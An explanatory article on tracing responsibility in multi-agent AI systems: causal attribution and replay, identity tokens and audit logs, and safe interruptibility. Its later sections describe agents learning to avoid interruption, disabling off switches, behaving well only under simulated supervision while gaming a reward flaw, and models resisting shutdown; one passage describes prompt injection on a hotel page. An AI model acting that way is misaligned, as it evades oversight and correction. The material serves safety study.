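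Shapley values are also useful when two errors do harm only together, as the two Amazon pricing rules did. Correcting either error prevents the harm, so each looks fully responsible and the harm seems to be counted twice. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested a Shapley method on an artificial three-step run in which two of the steps did harm only together. The method assigned those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero, for a total very close to the correct 0.91. This shows that the method works on a very small run where the correct answer is known.

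Running time is the main obstacle for larger systems, because $n$ agents form $2^n$ groups and an exact calculation has to evaluate them all. Eleven agents form 2,048 groups. If each group needs 20 one-minute runs to estimate a probability, the calculation takes about 28 days. Twenty agents would take about 40 years. The evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face had about 1,200 agents, for which the number of groups has more than 360 digits.

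Shah therefore samples random orders instead of trying them all. This makes the computation manageable, but small shares are hard to measure. In a unanimous vote of 100 agents, each agent's true share is 1%, and 100 random orders would estimate it with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Cutting that error to a tenth of the share would take 10,000 orders and about a million evaluations. This vote doesn't need sampling, because interchangeable agents have equal shares, but we can't assume equal shares when agents do different work.

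### Replay as evidence

All these measures depend on what would have happened otherwise. An investigator can ask a model to guess, or can restore an earlier point in the run, change one thing and let the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run should have evidence from such a rerun. In an experiment they describe, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory, which raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading only the log would see the same claim in both cases and could easily miss that its apparent source mattered.

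Agents act partly at random, so one successful replay proves little. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several proposed replacements leads to success. Suppose that a rerun from a harmless step succeeds by luck 5% of the time. With ten proposals, that step has a

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

chance of taking the blame. The remedy is a placebo, in which the investigator also replays the original action several times and subtracts its success rate.

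*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this method to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run in a simulated retailer's back office and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, checks that all earlier observations match the original run, and lets the original agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the old one. Across 62 failures, replacements from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points compared with the old actions, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five models at intervening in live ones, so skill at diagnosis doesn't guarantee skill at intervention.

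The score has an advantage over labelled logs because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which step was decisive. But it rewards an effective repair even if that repair comes long after the original cause. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that the agent repeated in most fresh attempts and that recurred in at least 80% of replays. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would need a different approach, such as restoring the run to a point where failure had already become likely.

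Even a good set of replays gives only a probability about the original incident. Suppose 60 of 100 replays fail with the original handoff and 30 of 100 fail with a corrected one. At least half of the 60 failures would have succeeded with the corrected handoff, so there is at least a 50% chance that correcting it would have prevented the original failure. The chance could be higher, but replays alone can't show by how much.

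An earlier state can be hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each of 24 saved states from a test environment whose tools failed at random. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing only the copies would therefore have missed the error. The saved files omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it too made every copy match the original run. The test used no language model, and the final grade was the same in every case, so it is unclear how often such a mismatch would change a verdict.

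Hosted language models add randomness that outsiders can't recreate. Shah points out that their outputs can vary even at the most deterministic setting, because the provider processes many users' requests together. A model that runs alone on local hardware with a fixed random seed can reproduce its outputs exactly.

The environment may also have changed since the incident. The airline may have sold the seats and changed its fares, and a hotel's sales agent may now run on a newer model. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects, but most incidents that matter involve them. An investigator can replay the run against a copy of the airline's system, but the result is reliable only if the copy closely matches the real system.

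Correcting an agent's notes while leaving the damage in place creates a different problem, because the agent faces a situation that never existed. The damage can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from clean code and 36.5% when they inherited their predecessors' code.

A team running customer-service agents would benefit from the practice in *CARE* (2026), which is to replay a case where feasible, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the team still can't isolate the cause, it leaves the case labelled "multi-cause or unknown", so that nobody retrains a model to work around a broken tool.

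### Whether responsibility moves to the design

Some failures cannot be traced to particular agents, however good the replay is, because the cause is spread across many of them. On one view, nobody can then fairly be held responsible, because no single agent made a difference. This was true of each voter in the 11–0 decision and of each of the ten agents searching for fares. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between organisations are beyond any one organisation's controls. Even complete records may not settle such cases, and researchers still dispute what caused the 2010 Flash Crash in US share prices.

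*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues instead that the cause is sometimes a fault in shared files, an outdated permission or a gap in checking, and that blaming the agent nearest to the failure leads people to repair a part that worked correctly. Chockler and Halpern's measure can express this if the payment rule is included among the causes. If the builder had required a person's approval and that person had refused, the payment would have been stopped even with a vote of 11 to 0. The rule therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each vote still has 1/6. Similarly, a quota of 100 searches per agent would have kept the ten agents within their allowance.

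The votes may also not be independent. If all eleven agents run on the same model with the same prompt, one change to the prompt could switch every vote. The outcome would then have one large cause instead of eleven small ones, and that cause would be attributable to whoever wrote the prompt.

A design choice should count against a builder only if a competent builder would have known about the risk and had the resources to build the alternative. Without this limit, which comes from the idea of blame, builders would be responsible for everything, because they could always have built something else or nothing at all. Replaying the same day's requests with the quota in place can help to check whether the alternative would have worked. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, so the numbers can inform a judgement about fault but can't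 replace it.

With that limit, the second position is better wherever a single organisation governs the whole system. When many agents each contribute to an outcome, no one agent can be singled out as guilty, but the organisation can still find the rule it should have set. The first position is stronger in open environments. If agents from fifty companies overload a small hotel's website, each making a few reasonable queries, none of the companies could have prevented it alone. The hotel can limit how many requests each visitor makes, but it contributed to the overload only by having a website.

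## Tracing an agent's action to an answerable person or organisation

Suppose an airline questions a company's purchase of a \$9,000 ticket to Sydney, and the company's logs show that the booking agent bought it. The company may still not know who asked for the ticket or who allowed the agent to spend that much. *Principal attribution* means establishing which person or organisation answers for an agent's action. Reid and colleagues describe several ways it can fail even when investigators have identified the agent.

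A shared account makes it hard to trace an action to one person or agent. If the booking agent logs in to the airline as "travel-team", and so do six employees and two other agents, the airline's record leaves nine possible buyers. Employees who give an agent their own password create the same problem. The US standards agency NIST calls this a common pattern in *Back to the Future*, but gives no figure. Employees can then blame the agent for their own bad purchases, and they can't prove their innocence when the agent is at fault.

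When an agent serves several people, its name and owner don't show whose request it was carrying out, so the company has to record who requested each task. One task can also combine requests from several people. If a contractor asks for a flight in the team's chat and a manager adds that the client will pay for business class, the record should link the flight to the contractor and the class of travel to the manager. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South and colleagues (2025) report that no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

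Finally, an agent's identity may not be linked to any owner. South and colleagues point out that some services let any program register itself and collect credentials without a link to a developer or organisation. An agent can also lose its owner later, for example when the employee who set it up leaves. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a related risk, that identities remain after their agents are gone and leave unused credentials for someone to exploit.

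### What identifies an agent

A model's name is not specific enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that two agents from the same release share a version tag and a hash of the model's weights (a short fingerprint computed from them). If the booking agent starts ten sub-agents on one model, the hash can narrow an action down to those ten, but not to the one that took it. An internet address may not reliably identify a particular agent either.

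In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance, or separately running copy, of an AI system its own identifier. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system into service) could attach further information, such as certifications or a link to earlier incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that such an identifier could connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, who are often different parties and may each have to answer for a different part of what went wrong. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues add that identifiers would let people intervene against the particular agents causing harm. For example, a company could suspend one faulty sub-agent and leave the others running.

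A sub-agent may exist for only two minutes, so the company has to keep the record that links it to an owner long after the sub-agent has gone.

### Following one ticket

Suppose the contractor asks the booking agent for a trip, the booking agent starts a sub-agent to find a flight, and the sub-agent buys a ticket from the airline. The company needs roughly the following record.

| Link | Identities | Authority | Expiry | Request |
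|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor to booking agent | Contractor's staff account; agent instance 12 | Flights and hotels, up to \$3,000 | Friday, 17:00 | Conference in Sydney, two nights |
| Booking agent to sub-agent | Instance 12; instance 57 | One flight, up to \$1,200 | Today, 15:00 | Return flight from Brisbane |
| Sub-agent to airline | Instance 57, acting for the contractor | One purchase at \$640 | Today, 14:20 | Exact flight, fare and passenger |

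The airline's reply, with a booking reference and a time, completes the record. Without the middle row, the airline could say that instance 57 bought the ticket, but nobody could show who had started instance 57 or what it was supposed to do.

Programs can carry this information in *tokens*, digital documents that they present to gain access. The issuer signs each token with a secret key, and no one without that key can produce a valid signature. If the sub-agent changed its limit from \$1,200 to \$12,000, the signature would no longer match the token's contents, and the airline could reject the token.

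*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an earlier paper led by South, uses three tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, which authorises the agent to act for them and can state the task, its limits and an expiry time. Before granting access, the outside service checks that the third token refers to valid versions of the other two.

South and colleagues contrast this with impersonation, in which the agent uses the user's credentials. The service's log then looks the same whether the contractor or the agent bought the ticket. A delegated token has separate fields for the user and the agent, so the log can show both.

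Each token in the chain should grant no more than the one before it. In one method, the booking agent asks a central server for a narrower token to give to the sub-agent. This keeps control in one place but adds a delay at every step. Another method uses a type of token called a macaroon, which its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The issuer starts with a secret key $K$ and computes a code $s_0$. Each holder who adds a restriction $c_i$ computes a new code from the previous one:

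$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\text{token identifier}),\qquad s_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1},c_i).$$

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code, and nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. The booking agent adds "flights only", computes $s_1$ and passes on $s_1$ without $s_0$. The sub-agent can add further restrictions but can't remove "flights only", because it would need $s_0$. The issuer knows $K$, so it can recompute the codes and confirm that nobody has tampered with the restrictions.

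This formula does not identify who added a restriction, so a macaroon can limit a sub-agent's authority without showing who delegated it. To trace an action to its principal, each link also needs a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what, like the one the Cloud Security Alliance describes. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require services to check the whole chain. A service that checked only the last link could accept a sub-agent whose orchestrator never had the authority it passed on.

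Cancelling authority is harder than granting it. If the contractor calls off the trip at noon, a central server can refuse to issue new tokens, but tokens already in circulation may keep working until they expire. South and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow and pass on by themselves. They suggest limiting how many times an agent can use a token as well as how long it lasts. An agent that makes ten requests a second could use a one-hour token 36,000 times, but it could use a single-purchase token only once. The company should also record when the contractor cancelled, because the contractor has a good defence against paying for anything the agents bought later.

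### The confused deputy

Valid credentials can lead investigators to the wrong person. Suppose a calendar agent is allowed to read diaries but not to spend money. It finds an entry for a client visit and asks the booking agent to buy a plane ticket for Dana, an employee. The booking agent has permission to buy flights, so it buys the ticket. The log shows a purchase by the booking agent under the travel manager's authority, although neither Dana nor the manager asked for it.

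Security engineers call the booking agent in this story a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its permissions on behalf of another program that lacks them. Other software can have this problem too, but Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models particularly prone to it, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. In a related case, an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it and gives it the job.

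The remedy is to make the purchase depend on the requester's authority. The calendar agent would have to supply a token from someone entitled to buy the ticket, and payment software outside the model would check it. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh check before every privileged action, because the next step may not be authorised even if the request that started the task was valid.

These checks stop the calendar agent, but they don't catch a misleading instruction that arrives within a properly authorised task. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for agents to book the most expensive suite, which is known as prompt injection. The contractor's token permits the booking if the total stays below \$3,000. The record would show that the contractor delegated the spending, but investigators would need the text of the web page to see why the agent chose that room. They therefore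 need more than a log of identities and permissions to judge the contractor fairly.

### Records that can serve as evidence

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. If someone had asked the AI Village agents about their contact list, they would probably have confirmed that it existed. Software outside the agent should log its actions, and the agent should not have permission to change the log. South and colleagues favour recording actions at a gateway that every request must pass through, because the identities of both the user and the agent are available there.

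The log should also be append-only, which means that people can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones unnoticed. A common method links the entries in a hash chain. If $r_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is a hash function, then

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the previous fingerprint and the new entry are joined together. Changing entry 40 in a log of 100 entries changes the fingerprints from 40 to 100. An outsider who holds a copy of the last fingerprint can detect this.

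Without an outside copy, the company could alter entry 40 and recompute the other fingerprints. If it deposits the latest fingerprint with an independent party every hour, it can rewrite at most the past hour's entries without being caught. Even then, a hash chain can't reveal an unlogged action, which is another reason to record actions at a gateway.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends storing hashes of prompts and outputs instead of the texts. This protects personal information, but investigators can use a hash only to check a copy of the text that someone has kept. They need the agents' inputs to find the cause of a failure, so a company that follows this advice should keep the texts elsewhere, with tighter access, until the period for disputes has passed.

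Timestamps matter when authority changes during a task. Suppose the company records the contractor's cancellation at 12:00:00 and the airline records a purchase at 12:00:01. If their clocks can differ by two seconds, these records don't establish which came first. A numbered sequence of messages at the airline would settle the order if the company had also sent the cancellation to the airline.

When several organisations are involved, Reid and colleagues propose that each sign the records of its own agents' actions and that all use a shared identity scheme so that investigators can link the records. They caution that a signature proves only that the organisation has committed itself to a version of events, not that the action happened. The evidence is stronger when the company and the airline both sign a record of the same request under the same reference number, because neither can then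 change the amount in its own record without contradicting the other's.

### Standards and their use

Companies can already do much of this tracing internally. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can close the gaps in principal attribution when one organisation governs all the agents. South and colleagues likewise think that OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one app access a user's account on another, works well for agents that use tools within one company while the user is present.

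*AI Identity* (2026) is more critical of OAuth. The standard assumes that a person is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service, but agents may work overnight and pass a task through several services. Developers who use OAuth unmodified end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a permanent key with broad access, both of which make attribution harder. Extensions to OAuth let a user approve a request later on another device, or let an agent exchange the user's token for one that also identifies the agent. Much of the disagreement depends on whether "existing standards" includes these extensions.

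NIST is trying to turn the standards into practical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and tie those actions to human authorisation. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST received about 650 responses by email, and more respondents wanted to develop the current standards than to replace them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

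In October, NIST published ten principles for AI agents. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and should be unable to alter the record of its actions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST does not think current technology fully meets all ten. NIST has not yet published its practice guide, which will include worked examples.

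Identity systems for agents are also available as products. South and colleagues name Microsoft and Okta among the vendors, though in late 2025 different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited extent. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people expect more detailed control from identity systems than organisations have put in place. The availability of these products is therefore weak evidence of how many deployed agents have their own identities.

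A company could measure how well it can trace its agents' actions by sampling 100 actions from the records of its airline, bank and software suppliers. It would then count how many it can trace to a particular instance, a current owner and the person who made the request. The sample should come from outside records because the company's own list omits unregistered agents.

### Privacy and the cost of approval

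An identifier that helps investigators follow an agent can help others follow it too. If the contractor's agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a hotel and a clinic, the three could combine their records into a detailed profile. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

South and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove it has permission to act without revealing its identity, but they expect these methods to be hard to fit to existing standards and regulations. A simpler arrangement is to give the agent a different identifier for each service and have the company keep the list that connects them. After an incident, a service such as an airline could ask the company for the name. The airline would have to trust the company to answer honestly, and the list would be a valuable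 target for thieves.

Attribution also takes staff time and computing, though automatic logging takes little compared with human approval. In an example from South and colleagues, one instruction to reallocate an advertising budget leads to hundreds of actions within seconds, too many for anyone to review. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. The resulting record of consent is poor evidence of responsibility, even if the log is perfect, because the person never considered the action.

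It would be better to log every action automatically and ask for approval only when an action is expensive or hard to reverse. Google's Agent Payments Protocol supports something similar. The user signs an instruction and later signs an approval of the specific purchase. When the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can generate the approval itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the original instruction.

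### When nobody can require an identifier

In an open environment, a small hotel can't make every visitor's agent join an identity scheme. Chan and colleagues note that a service that deals only with agents could refuse those without identifiers, but that this is harder for a service that also deals with users who aren't agents. An agent turned away from the hotel's website could pretend to be a human guest.

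A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let agents sign their requests to websites. South and colleagues say it authenticates the platform running the agent, so the hotel might learn which company to contact but not which customer sent the agent. Honest operators have a reason to sign, because websites increasingly block unidentified bots, but someone running a harmful agent on their own computer has little reason to. The scheme would therefore be more useful to the hotel for recognising trustworthy agents than for finding harmful ones.

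The hotel can sometimes protect itself without knowing who the principal is. For example, it can require payment in advance, so it doesn't have to find anyone if the guest never arrives. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a 2026 conference that credit card rules currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. These arrangements can compensate people for lost money, but they are much less useful if an agent leaks confidential data.

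### Naming an owner and establishing fault

*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin identity". It argues that a court can't begin to assess whether a person was negligent until someone has identified the AI that acted and tied it to the person who sent it. This is a good reason to require identifiers, but a court still has to decide whether that person did anything wrong.

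The chain of tokens would lead to the contractor who got a ticket from the wrong airport. But the contractor's request was reasonable, and the mistake happened because the company allowed a handoff without a departure city. The token records who authorised the trip but has no field for who designed the handoff. To assess fault, investigators would also need a record of who set up the agents and approved their permissions.

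The law sometimes makes a principal pay without being at fault, as when an employer is liable for harm that an employee does at work. If courts applied a similar rule to agents, identifying the principal could nearly settle who pays. How far courts will do so is uncertain because the existing law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents, as Rinearson's panel discussed.

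A company can also name an owner who has no real control. An employee responsible for 400 agents has six minutes for each in a 40-hour week, which is too little to oversee their configuration and behaviour, as Reid and colleagues want an owner to do. When one of those agents causes harm, the manager who assigned all 400 to one person bears more responsibility than the employee named in the register.

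## Interruption and learning: when stopping an agent changes what it learns

Naming an owner for an agent helps little if that person can't stop it. But if the agent learns from experience, each interruption becomes part of that experience, and the agent may learn to avoid being interrupted.

Suppose a company trains its booking agent on past runs and rewards it for every completed purchase. Staff notice a purchase in time to interrupt it only if the agent announces it. Because they interrupt some of the announced purchases, announcing earns less reward on average, and the agent learns to buy without announcing. Staff then have fewer chances to use the stop button, even though it still works.

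### Stopping, learning and accepting correction

A working stop mechanism lets an authorised person halt the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this interruptibility, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's resistance to shutdown has no effect unless the surrounding program carries it out.

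An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, confusingly calls this property "interruptibility". The press has also confused it with the ability to stop an agent. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that newspapers described the early research as a "big red button", even though installing an off switch was never the hard part.

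Corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, covers more than safe interruptibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Yudkowsky treats safe interruptibility as one subproblem of corrigibility. A safely interruptible agent can still fail to repair a broken stop button, because it has learned nothing about the button.

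### The robot that stayed indoors

The formal theory began with Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

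Nobody wanted that. The designer chose the rewards correctly, and the bias comes entirely from the person who kept the robot dry.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. An interruption scheme has three parts. The function $I$ determines from the history so far whether to interrupt, for example because someone has pressed the button. The policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does during the interruption, such as standing still. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy, the agent actually follows

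$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)=\theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}}+(1-\theta_t I)\,\pi .$$

The agent sometimes ignores the button so that it can explore. A robot that people always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn what fetching a box is worth. So $\theta_t$ starts below 1 and rises towards it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient sets it to $1-1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the robot has visited a given state. After 100 visits the robot would still ignore 10% of button presses there, and after 10,000 visits 1%. Few operators would accept those rates in a machine that can hurt someone. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that slow schedules like this guard against an operator who interrupts at every step, and that a faster one may be enough in practice.

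A policy is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which the agent learns to act as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. In the long run, the agent acts as though it will never be interrupted again, even though it was interrupted often while learning.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa needs a change

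Whether an agent meets this condition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\times\text{target}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the agent received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, the targets are

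$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent really takes next. Q-learning looks at the best action available in the new state, whereas Sarsa looks at what happened there, including anything an operator forced the agent to do.

Orseau and Armstrong's smallest example has two states and $\gamma=0.5$, so each step of delay halves a point's value. In state 1 the agent can stay for 0.9 points or move to state 2 for 1 point. In state 2 it can earn another point, unless an operator interrupts and forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, earning a point at every step is worth $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8, so the agent should move.

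Suppose both algorithms have learned these values. The agent moves to state 2, receives 1 point, and the operator interrupts. The forced action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 2, so its value is $0.5\times2=1$. Q-learning's target for the move is $1+0.5\times2=2$, as before, while Sarsa's is $1+0.5\times1=1.5$. If the operator interrupts half the visits to state 2, Sarsa's average target is 1.75, which is less than 1.8, and it falls further as the other estimates fall. Sarsa eventually stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

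*Safe-Sarsa* fixes this with a small change. After an interruption, it computes its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. In the example, the target for the move goes back to 2 if the agent would have carried on.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) tries a different remedy for an agent that learns to leave a rewarding spot, disable the interruption button and come back. While the operator moves the agent away, a modified button feeds it a simulation in which it is still on that spot, so it never experiences the interruption as a loss.

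Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Q-learning result to any change that a supervisor makes to an agent's actions. They also showed that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it optimises. This corrected the usual explanation, that Q-learning is safe because it can learn about one policy while following another. A version of Sarsa much like Safe-Sarsa learns only about its own policy and ignores interruptions too. An algorithm that maximises the reward it actually receives will take interruptions into account, because they affect that reward.

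The experiments tested this on two small grids. On one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. On the other, the agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal, which gave it a small immediate reward but made its later moves erratic.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, modified to ignore interruptions | No | Yes |
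| Sarsa, unmodified | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep what earns the most reward. The table shows the drawback of safe interruptibility. An algorithm that ignores an operator's interference also ignores damage to itself, because in both cases something other than its own choice determines what it does.

In a third experiment, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit. A supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt reasonably prefer the Q-learning agent, although it earns less, because its behaviour shows the supervisor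 that the reward is wrong.

Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the argument, made by some people, that any sufficiently intelligent agent will resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that great ability to learn doesn't by itself lead an agent to avoid interruption. No real computer could run this agent, however, so we can infer little from the proof about what developers will build.

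### When stopping one agent teaches another

Several safely interruptible agents don't necessarily form a safely interruptible system. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing. The cars are rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized slightly for driving too close together. Adam, in front, often takes over and brakes. Bob, behind him, never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close, and both cars go faster when he doesn't brake, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. If it then snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

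Adam's brakes work throughout. Giving each car a learning algorithm that is safe for a single agent wouldn't prevent the problem, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. Someone in Adam's place could also brake selectively to teach the car behind a dangerous habit.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to such cases. It compares the agent with the best policy, but the best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and agents that adapt to one another may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at single learning steps. A system has *dynamic safe interruptibility* if it meets two conditions for any $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, even as $\theta_t$ rises to 1. And for every agent $i$,

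$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\big)=P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\big).$$

How often interruptions take effect must not change the probability of any possible new table, given all $m$ agents' current tables, the state and the action.

Whether Q-learning agents meet this definition depends on what $a_t$ covers. A *joint-action learner* sees what every agent did and stores a value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners meet the definition if they explore enough and their update rule doesn't itself depend on $\theta$. An *independent learner* stores values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Independent learners with the same update rule don't meet the definition.

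A matching game shows why. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if they match. In the proof, an operator can force A to play 0 and B to play 1, but interrupting B alone is enough to show the problem. Suppose B prefers 0 and plays it in 90% of rounds, and the operator then forces B to play 1 in 80% of rounds. B now plays 0 in only $0.2\times0.9=18\%$ of rounds. If B's preference stays fixed for now, A learns the following values as an independent learner.

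| A's action | No interruptions | B interrupted in 80% of rounds | Interrupted rounds discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Play 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

A switches to 1 although nobody has interrupted it. When the operator leaves, B returns to 0, and the two agents fail to match in most rounds until one of them relearns.

A joint-action learner would instead learn that two 0s or two 1s earn 1 point and that anything else earns nothing, which stays true whatever the operator does. But it still has to choose a number, and if it does so by predicting what B will play, the interruptions affect its choice. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that their definition would need extending to cover this. The number of values a joint-action learner stores also grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, it stores 9,765,625 values for every state,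 while an independent learner stores five.

The last column of the table shows their remedy for independent learners. After each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether any agent was interrupted, and if one was, they all discard that step. This restores the original values but leaves the agents with less experience to learn from. In the matching game, they discard 80% of the rounds. If 100 agents are each interrupted independently in 10% of steps, only about one step in 38,000 is free of interruptions.

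Discarding can also introduce its own bias. Suppose a road leads to ice in 20% of trips and the operator takes over only once the car is on the ice. If those trips are discarded, the road never leads to ice in the remaining record. El Mhamdi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the action and not on its result. This assumption is demanding, because people who watch a system often wait to see what happens before they intervene.

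Even when both conditions hold, interruptions make some situations more common than others. Where several stable outcomes are possible, they may push the agents towards one of them.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The proofs cover agents that keep learning from rewards while they work and that can list every state in a table. Most language-model agents don't fit this description. Developers train the model and then freeze it, so stopping a booking agent on Tuesday doesn't change the model that runs on Wednesday. From then on, the trained policy is what matters. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) considers fixed policies that don't select actions that would evade shutdown, even if such actions are available.

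Training doesn't reliably produce such a policy. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some current models have acted against shutdown in tests. Safe interruptibility alone would not solve this problem, which is one of corrigibility. The problem is also one reason to build the stop mechanism outside the model, since *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) concludes that only enforcement reliably stops a running agent.

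Interruptions can still affect a later model through its training data. Developers who train language models on rewards mostly use policy-search methods, which adjust the model directly towards behaviour that earned more reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies also search directly for a better policy, and agents trained with them learned to disable the off switch. It would be unwise to assume that a guarantee for Q-learning covers a model trained by policy search.

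Suppose 80 of every 100 purchases by the booking agent from the start of this section would turn out well, announced or not, and staff interrupt 30 of every 100 announced ones. If staff choose at random and an interrupted purchase earns nothing, announcing scores 0.56 and buying silently scores 0.80. Discarding the interrupted runs brings announcing back to 0.80. But competent staff choose selectively. If they stop all 20 bad purchases and 10 good ones by mistake, the 70 runs left after discarding are all good, and announcing scores 1.00. The model is then never penalised for the 20 bad purchases, because they are no longer in the data.

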